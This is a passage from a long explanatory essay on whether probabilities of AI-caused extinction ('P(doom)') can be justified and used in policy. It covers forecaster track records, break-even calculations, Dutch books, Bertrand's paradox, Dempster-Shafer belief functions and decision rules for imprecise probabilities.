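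A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Metaculus explains in a review of the evidence that earlier claims of parity were less convincing because most came from questions whose answers were already known and might have leaked to the models. Metaculus and ForecastBench both use questions about the future.

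But these questions are very unlike the one about extinction. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Half of ForecastBench's questions come automatically from data series such as share prices. Forecasters on such questions have many similar past cases to learn from, and they find out within months whether they were right.

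Success on these questions may even depend on a habit of favoring the status quo, which would fail in a catastrophe. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for forecasting car deliveries, and it helps explain why the rule of no change did so well in the 2022 tournament. The skeptics of 2023 reasoned about AI in the same way. If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, though, forecasters who reason this way will keep scoring well until shortly before it happens.

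Forecasters with similar short-run skill also seem able to reach very different estimates of AI risk. Kauk's language models typically gave 10%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38%. Some of the gap must come from differences in the questions they were asked, and Kauk's models lacked the news searches and other tools that the best bots use. The ability of related systems to forecast car deliveries is not enough reason to adopt the 10% estimate.

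AI forecasters could still help test whether skill lasts over longer periods. A model whose training data ends in 2022 can forecast events of 2026 today, so researchers could check its four-year forecasts immediately. They would have to keep later information out of its search results, which has proved difficult.

The next evidence about human forecasters will come in 2030, when another group of the tournament's questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and experts 9%. If the people who were most accurate by 2025 are no better than the rest by 2030, there will be little reason to rely on short-run records for 2100. If they are still better, their skill will have lasted eight years, about a tenth of the time between the tournament and the end of the century.

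## Is a number justified without past cases, a theory or a track record?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before the next tournament results, which are due in 2030. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that officials should leave estimates of P(doom) out of those decisions. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they say nobody has justified any of the published estimates well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of them.

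### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts them, and that a belief many reasonable people dispute isn't enough. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before paying for defenses. If the government forbids a company to release its AI models openly because of a 10% chance of extinction, the company can fairly ask for evidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could try to justify the estimate with past cases, a theory or good judgment.

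Past cases work well for car insurance. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers are the *reference class*, and choosing a different one might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

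Plentiful data on smaller disasters may not help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation assumes that it continues over a further ten-millionfold range. A slight deviation from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

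A theory can replace past cases when the system is simple enough. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the way frequency varies with energy to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

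Forecasters must then rely on judgment. Grey and Segerie, who take the danger seriously, agree that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Their written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to speculation, but they doubt that these forecasters knew anything that made their hunches better than other people's.

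People sometimes trust a forecast that the forecaster can't explain if that forecaster's earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could justify this trust for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the correct probability is one in a million. Each answers a different set of questions, with correct probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster is better.

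That number is so large because 99% of the questions in the setup aren't about rare events. A researcher who suspected the second forecaster could ask only about rare events. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 1% is probably too high, because a correct 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This test can detect persistent exaggeration of small risks, but it needs rare events that resolve soon, and a forecaster who passes it could still be wrong about AI. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem than the score's insensitivity.

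Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0% on an event that then happens, so they expect unsure forecasters to report the upper end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should report about 0.5%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it is also the right figure for a decision about expected losses.

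They conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that would help even if the risk were negligible. They would still let officials use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Hubinger's post brought this dispute to a much wider audience. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and suggests that people believe such figures because of the speaker's reputation rather than any method. Gold accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs, but argues that journalists and the public assume a 10% from the head of alignment at Anthropic is an expert's estimate based on evidence. Gold therefore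 wants researchers to explain publicly how AI could go wrong without giving a number.

This would remove some false precision, but also information. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her P(doom) of 15% as optimistic, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as evidence that numbers communicate poorly. But without the number, people would have heard only that Khan was an optimist and would not have noticed how differently she was using the word.

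Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as fraud with faked videos. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how high the risk of extinction is.

Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that even an accurate number might not be much use. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard mainly against a system that escapes control, a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or a gradual transfer of authority to machines.

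Harford also describes a partial remedy, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In it, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest kind at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, but how much they can learn from the results about the largest kind depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes. The terrorism calculation shows how risky it can be to assume that they do.

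### What a decision implies

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that decision-makers act on a probability even if they never state one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers and which broke apart after launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support them, but NASA still had to choose whether to launch or wait. In such cases, doing nothing is one of the options, and people may have only rough expert judgments for comparing it with the others.

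A short calculation shows which probability a choice implies. If officials weigh only costs and benefits, a safety rule is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is higher than:

break-even probability = cost of the rule / (value of avoiding the catastrophe × share of catastrophes the rule would prevent)

Suppose the rule costs $50 billion and would cut the probability of AI-caused extinction by a tenth. The government values avoiding the deaths of 8 billion people at $125,000 each, or $1,000 trillion in total. The rule is then worth its cost if the probability of extinction without it is above 0.05%. A government that rejects the rule on these terms is acting as though the probability were lower than that, even if no official has stated a number.

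The choice shows only whether the government's estimate is above or below 0.05%. Individual decisions are just as uninformative. Gowers felt far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, but he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because the stakes were so high. That decision would make sense whether he put the risk at 1% or 30%.

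A commenter on the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* proposes a hypothetical bet to anyone who denies having a probability. The person will learn what superintelligent AI did to a separate world, and will receive a billion dollars if it didn't kill everyone there or pay one cent if it did. The commenter thinks that anyone who accepts must have an implied probability, but accepting shows only that the person is less than 99.999999999% sure of doom. The post's author replied that they would be more willing to take lopsided bets than bets near 50-50, which is how someone with no single number might behave.

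The break-even formula also requires the share of catastrophes that the rule would prevent, which P(doom) doesn't provide. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected more fundamentally that it is unclear what a world without AI safety measures would look like. Analysts can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, and then how much a defense would reduce it. AI poses no danger if nobody acts, since people have to build the systems, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of development. The commenter concluded that the whole probabilistic approach is useless for AI, but a government can compare two specific policies without imagining a world that has neither. To do so, it needs an estimate of the risk under each policy, which surveys rarely collect.

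Bayesians also favor stating a probability because other people can then challenge it. For example, critics can already dispute Carlsmith's estimate of a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070. Calling the risk "serious" or "negligible" gives them much less to dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. This is a reasonable way to decide who has to argue first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and the people an unrestricted company endangers haven't agreed to that danger.

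### What consistency requires

Bayesians require a person's credences to follow the rules of probability. Their best-known argument for this concerns bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. They would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so they would pay $1.02 to get back $1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss.

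The AI Impacts survey produced a similar inconsistency, with medians of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general and 10% for the same outcome from loss of control alone. Different people gave the two answers, but suppose one person held both credences. A bookmaker could sell them a $1 ticket on the narrower outcome for 10 cents, and buy from them a $1 ticket on the broader outcome for 5 cents:

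| What happens | Ticket they bought | Ticket they sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | −$0.10 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Catastrophe from loss of control | +$0.90 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| Catastrophe from another AI cause | −$0.10 | −$0.95 | −$1.05 |

According to the Dutch book theorem, such a trap can be constructed for anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose credences obey the rules. A person who gives doom 1% and survival 99% is therefore safe from the trap, as is one who gives doom 90% and survival 10%. The rules limit how a person's probabilities fit together but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they put almost no limit on which probabilities to start with.

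The argument has weaknesses even as a case for consistency. People can refuse to bet, and nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that inconsistent people can also guarantee themselves a profit, for example by selling the two 51-cent tickets instead of buying them. He called this a "Czech book". His solution is to assume that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Consistent people can then make guaranteed profits too, so inconsistency no longer has an advantage. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the original argument, thought the losing bets only reveal the real fault, which is a kind of inconsistency.

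Avoiding a sure loss also doesn't require a single number. Someone who would buy a ticket on doom only for less than 1 cent, and sell one only for more than 20 cents, would avoid both kinds of sure loss.

### Dividing the possibilities

If consistency permits both 1% and 90%, people need another way to choose a starting point. One traditional proposal is the *principle of indifference*, which gives all possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Nobody knows what superhuman AI will do, so someone applying this principle might start with a 50% chance each of extinction and survival.

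But if we give every outcome an equal share, the probability of extinction depends on how we divide the future, even when we have learned nothing new about AI. With only two outcomes, survival and extinction, extinction gets 50%. The AI Impacts survey used five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and equal shares would give the worst one 20%. If we list ten kinds of society in which humans survive and count extinction as a single outcome, extinction gets 1 in 11, or about 9%.

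Using the finest possible divisions doesn't solve the problem, as the forum post on counting arguments shows with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equal-sided triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to draw it:

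- Choose the line's two endpoints evenly around the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random and then a point evenly along it, and draw the line through that point at a right angle to the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose the line's midpoint evenly from the area inside the circle. The answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its possibilities equally, and nothing in the word "random" favors one method over the others.

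The post uses the puzzle against a common argument for a high risk. According to that argument, a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and very few of them are compatible with human survival, so the AI will probably have a dangerous one. But the proportion of safe goals, like the proportion of long lines, depends on the method of counting. One commenter replied that safe goals will be rare under almost any method that doesn't build in very specific assumptions. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution can easily favor legs because it doesn't choose sequences at random. Training doesn't choose an AI's goals at random either, so whether it tends to favor goals that leave people alive depends on the training methods and can't be settled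 by counting possible goals.

Modesty can also lead people to start from a bad estimate. The blogger titotal imagines asking someone who knows little about volcanoes for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. This person says 5%, because being 99% sure that there won't be one seems arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Ignorance about an event doesn't justify thinking it either fairly likely or extremely unlikely, and for AI there is no equivalent of the geological record to check a guess against.

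### When the argument may be wrong

People who do have an argument for their number face another difficulty. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility of a flaw:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

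In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The prediction was too low because the physicists had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model.

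The safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroyed planets, observers would find themselves only on planets that had survived. Their corrected calculation still found a tiny risk, which shows that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is flawed.

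Extremely small probabilities deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far greater than that.

The same formula applies to arguments about AI. The strongest optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories gave each of four safeguards a 90% chance of working, which left a 0.01% risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this reasoning is flawed, perhaps because the safeguards would fail together, and that the risk is 5% if so. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%, which is six times the original estimate. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possible flaw.

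Doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates in the same way. If an argument implies a 95% risk but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the overall estimate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%, or 77%.

| Result of the argument | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Revised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 9% |
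| 95% | 20% | 5% | 77% |

The possibility of error barely changes estimates in the middle, so it is a poor objection to an estimate of 10%. It isn't a complete answer to an estimate of 95%, either. To bring that estimate down to 10% with the same 5% fallback, we would need to be about 94% sure that the argument is flawed. We would have to find a particular mistake to justify that much doubt, because the general fact that people make mistakes isn't enough.

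The first two rows differ only in the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that the probability that a model is wrong, and the risk if it is, can't be calculated from the model itself. Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument therefore depends on the kind of judgment the argument was supposed to replace.

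Applying the correction twice would also be a mistake. It is meant for the output of an argument, such as the product of the probabilities of several steps. A superforecaster who says 0.38% after months of discussion may already have allowed for errors in the arguments they heard.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each give a 0.01% risk and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. If the risk is 5% when both are flawed, the total risk is about 0.0105%, hardly more than the 0.01% that each argument gives. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as the idea that developers will notice dangerous behavior in time, and a mistake in a shared assumption would undermine both arguments.

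### Four standards for an estimate

Much of the dispute comes from people using different standards for a justified number. The least demanding is *consistency* with the person's other probabilities. A lone figure like Hubinger's meets it easily because it has no other figure to conflict with. Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises are also consistent with his overall estimate, which is their product. The survey medians that were higher for loss of control than for all AI causes combined don't meet the standard, although they describe a group and not one person's beliefs.

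A better estimate is also *responsive to evidence*, meaning that the person who gave it would revise it by a sensible amount after learning something relevant. Some current estimates at least partly meet this standard. The LEAP experts' median for mass death by 2100 rose from 2% to 10% when they assumed rapid progress instead of slow, and participants in the 2023 project named discoveries that would change their minds. The college graduates whose median for extinction fell 750,000-fold when the question changed weren't responding to evidence about extinction. Most public figures who give a P(doom) haven't explained what would raise or lower it, so nobody can tell whether their estimates meet the standard.

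Nobody has *shown any of the estimates to be accurate*, and good results on short-run questions don't fill that gap.

Whether an estimate is *fit for public policy* depends on the policy. The $50 billion rule was worth adopting if the risk of extinction was above 0.05%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both higher, so a government wouldn't have to decide which group to believe. It would still need good evidence that the rule could prevent one extinction in ten. If the rule would prevent only one in a thousand, the break-even probability would rise to 5%, and neither median would justify it.

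An equally effective rule that cost $1 trillion would have a break-even probability of 1%, which lies between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most persuasive here, because the government would be imposing a huge cost by choosing one group's judgment over another's, with no track record to justify the choice. Rejecting the rule because the superforecasters say 0.38% would also mean choosing one group's judgment without such a record. For such a decision, officials need evidence about particular systems and safeguards, and an explicit view on who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete.

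## What can be reported instead of a single probability?

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone can say 5% after studying a thousand similar cases or after a minute's thought. In a May 2026 brief for policymakers, Lohn argues that AI risk analysts should also report how strong the evidence is on each side and how much they don't know.

### Randomness and ignorance

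Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. They can't predict the next roll, partly because of randomness (which face will land upwards) and partly because of ignorance (what is on the other three faces). Looking at those faces would remove the ignorance but not the randomness. The person can give three different figures for a star:

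- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one face definitely has a star, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Four faces could have stars, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- The estimated probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

Belief and Plausibility come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn thinks the theory suits AI because ignorance matters far more than randomness there. For example, even if AI models recommend tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crises, nobody knows how far real leaders would follow their advice.

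An analyst can write an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

[certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance] = [C, N, I]

Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For stars on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Unlike probabilities, Beliefs in an outcome and its opposite can both be low. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, Belief in his guilt is 80%, but Belief in his innocence is zero, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable isn't evidence of either.

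### Equal Belief, unequal probabilities

The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial project began with a median of 0.1%, and the concerned participants with 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

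On these numbers, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. If so, examining the skeptics' evidence that AI is safe would explain more of their dispute than gathering more evidence that AI is dangerous.

Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. The reasons participants gave suggest otherwise, since the concerned side relied on evidence for catastrophe (past extinctions) and the skeptics relied on evidence against it (the slow pace of most change).

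### Converting ignorance into a probability

The last column of the table depends on Lohn's conversion formula:

probability = C / (C + N)

*The intersection probability* (2022) calls this kind of conversion a "relative belief transform". It leaves out the ignorance and assumes, in effect, that the hidden faces of the die have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones. That is a fair guess when half the faces are visible, but Lohn also applies the formula to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. This is like seeing four faces of a thousand-sided die, finding one star, and putting the chance of rolling a star at 25%. If the three blank faces had been hidden too, the formula would give 100%, and with no evidence at all it would divide zero by zero.

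A more common conversion splits the ignorance evenly between the outcomes:

probability = C + I/2

The even split turns the same triplet into 49.9%, twice Lohn's figure. In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to a starting probability of 50%, which would also give about 50%. Applied to the table, the even split gives the skeptics 25% and the concerned group 50%, reducing their disagreement from 250-fold to twofold.

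The two groups can still have equal Belief with an even split, but only with different triplets. The skeptics would need [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001], which leaves them almost no ignorance, and the concerned group would need [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. An analyst therefore can't work out a triplet from a published P(doom) without knowing how the forecaster handled ignorance, so it would be better to ask the forecaster.

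Philippe Smets, in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), defends the even split as the only rational conversion for someone who has to bet. But Denœux points out in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) that the even split, like the principle of indifference, depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If the analyst lists four kinds of survival instead of one, the probability of catastrophe falls from 50% to 20%. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls it ironic that the even split brings back the principle people adopted Belief and Plausibility to avoid.

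### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%. If they are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers their evidence independent can multiply the numbers in pairs:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

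*Dempster's rule* discards the contradictory 0.29 and rescales the rest to total 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, and Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. *Yager's rule* treats the contradiction as ignorance. Belief is then 3%, and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

The choice between Dempster's rule and Yager's rule depends on why the sources conflict. Dempster's rule suits sources reliable enough for an analyst to dismiss contradictory combinations of their claims as impossible. If two experts contradict each other because neither understands the subject well, Yager's rule keeps that uncertainty in the combined result.

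Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell a case from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh that shows how badly Dempster's rule can fail. One doctor assigns 99% to meningitis, another assigns 99% to concussion, and both assign the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumor a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance.

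How the analyst interprets the experts' remaining 85% and 80% matters even more than the choice of rule. Lohn works through two other interpretations. In one, the remainder is pure ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, which changes the triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Reading of the experts' answers | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
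|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule in effect treats both experts as having started at 50% and then found independent evidence against catastrophe. Combining the 15% estimate with an exact copy of itself by Dempster's rule lowers the figure to 3%, even though the copy adds no information. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem, as does the "cautious rule" that Denœux (2007) proposes in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, under which repeating an opinion changes nothing.

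### Is Belief the right quantity?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true.

In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But Paul's Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learns the filling, Belief rises to 50% whether it is ham or turkey, because one side of the coin now guarantees a win. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, even though the chance of winning would stay at 50% either way.

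Pearl also shows that the gap between Belief and Plausibility can disappear even when the true probability is still unknown. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be the one. A jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The first prisoner's probability of guilt could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50%, but Dempster's rule gives 50% for both Belief and Plausibility.

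Belief is the right measure for some questions. *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), an email from Pearl to other researchers, describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and will do so only if there is no alternative. This teacher needs to know the probability that the timetable will *force* them to work that day. A government weighing the expected deaths from AI instead needs the probability that a catastrophe will happen, whether or not today's evidence could prove it.

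Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for Belief and Plausibility as a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence of the same abstract, Pearl adds that the available ways of combining evidence can't make use of this richness, and that simpler methods compete with them. Pearl would use a triplet to update a probability the person already has, by multiplying their odds by:

(C + I) / (N + I)

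For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this is 0.998, so someone who started at 1% would stay at almost exactly 1%, and someone who started at 50% at almost exactly 50%. This seems a better reading of the triplet than 25% or 50%, because evidence that weak should hardly change anyone's mind.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that none is always best. Lohn also acknowledges that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had less practice with Belief than with probability. But it may be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what they say. Lohn mainly aims for clearer communication rather than greater accuracy.

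Lohn also expects that high Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy. Those figures alone would be a poor reason for it, because a danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%. The brief's practical advice, which is more modest and much easier to accept, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

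### Ranges and the rules for using them

Another option is to report a range. Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability* and usually represent it as a set of probabilities that the person considers compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untossed coin that might be biased. A single probability would be 50% for both coins, but a set can contain only 50% for the tossed coin and everything from 0 to 100% for the untossed one.

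With a single probability, an official can choose the option with the best expected result. With a range, each option has a range of expected results, and the official needs a further rule to compare them. The $1 trillion safety measure considered earlier is a good test. It would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, and the government values avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion. If the range runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, the expected losses, including the cost of the measure, are:

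| | Risk is 0.38% | Risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | $3.8 trillion | $30 trillion |
| With the measure | $4.4 trillion | $28 trillion |

Different rules give different advice:

- *Maximality*, as the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines it, rules out an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. The government may adopt the measure or reject it.
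- *Maximin* compares the worst cases and picks the less bad one. The government should adopt the measure, because $28 trillion is less than $30 trillion.
- *Minimax regret* compares how much each choice could cost relative to the best alternative. Adopting the measure could turn out $0.6 trillion worse than rejecting it, and rejecting it could turn out $2 trillion worse than adopting it, so the government should adopt it.
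- The *Hurwicz rule* takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The government should adopt the measure if it gives the worst case more than about 24% of the weight.

All of these rules still require judgment. In this example, choosing a Hurwicz weight amounts to choosing a single probability from the range. Maximin depends entirely on the highest probability that officials include in the range. If they extended the range to 50%, maximin would support spending almost $50 trillion on the same one-tenth reduction. Denœux uses an investment example to show that, under minimax regret, adding a new option can reverse the ranking of two existing ones, even if nobody chooses the new one.

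A range can still show which decisions depend on the dispute. All four rules support the earlier $50 billion measure, which is worth its cost at both ends of the range.

But a wide range may give no guidance. If it ran from 0.01% to 50%, maximality would allow the government to reject even the $50 billion measure. Critics call this paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in response that the evidence sometimes doesn't favor either option, and that a theory of belief should be able to represent that. This is a fair defense of ranges as descriptions of belief. Officials still have to choose, though, and they would need some other basis for choosing.

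A range of 0 to 100% also prevents learning from evidence such as the failed safety test in the pooling example. That test multiplied everyone's odds of catastrophe by four, which would raise a range of 1% to 50% to one of 3.9% to 80%. It would leave a range of 0 to 100% unchanged, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 0 or 100%, and more evidence of this kind wouldn't help. Someone who starts with complete ignorance in this sense can learn only by first excluding the extremes, which takes some judgment about AI.

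*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that perfectly rational people never have ranges of probabilities. In one version of the argument, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets on the same toss, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if the person's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15, and maximality lets them refuse both and miss the certain $5.

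Some decision rules do forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's standards of rationality are too strict, and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. For governments, the example is a good reason to consider related policies together. One policy might be beneficial only if AI proves dangerous, and another only if it proves safe. Officials who review them separately could reject both, even if adopting the pair would be worthwhile in either case.

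### Forecasts that depend on a condition

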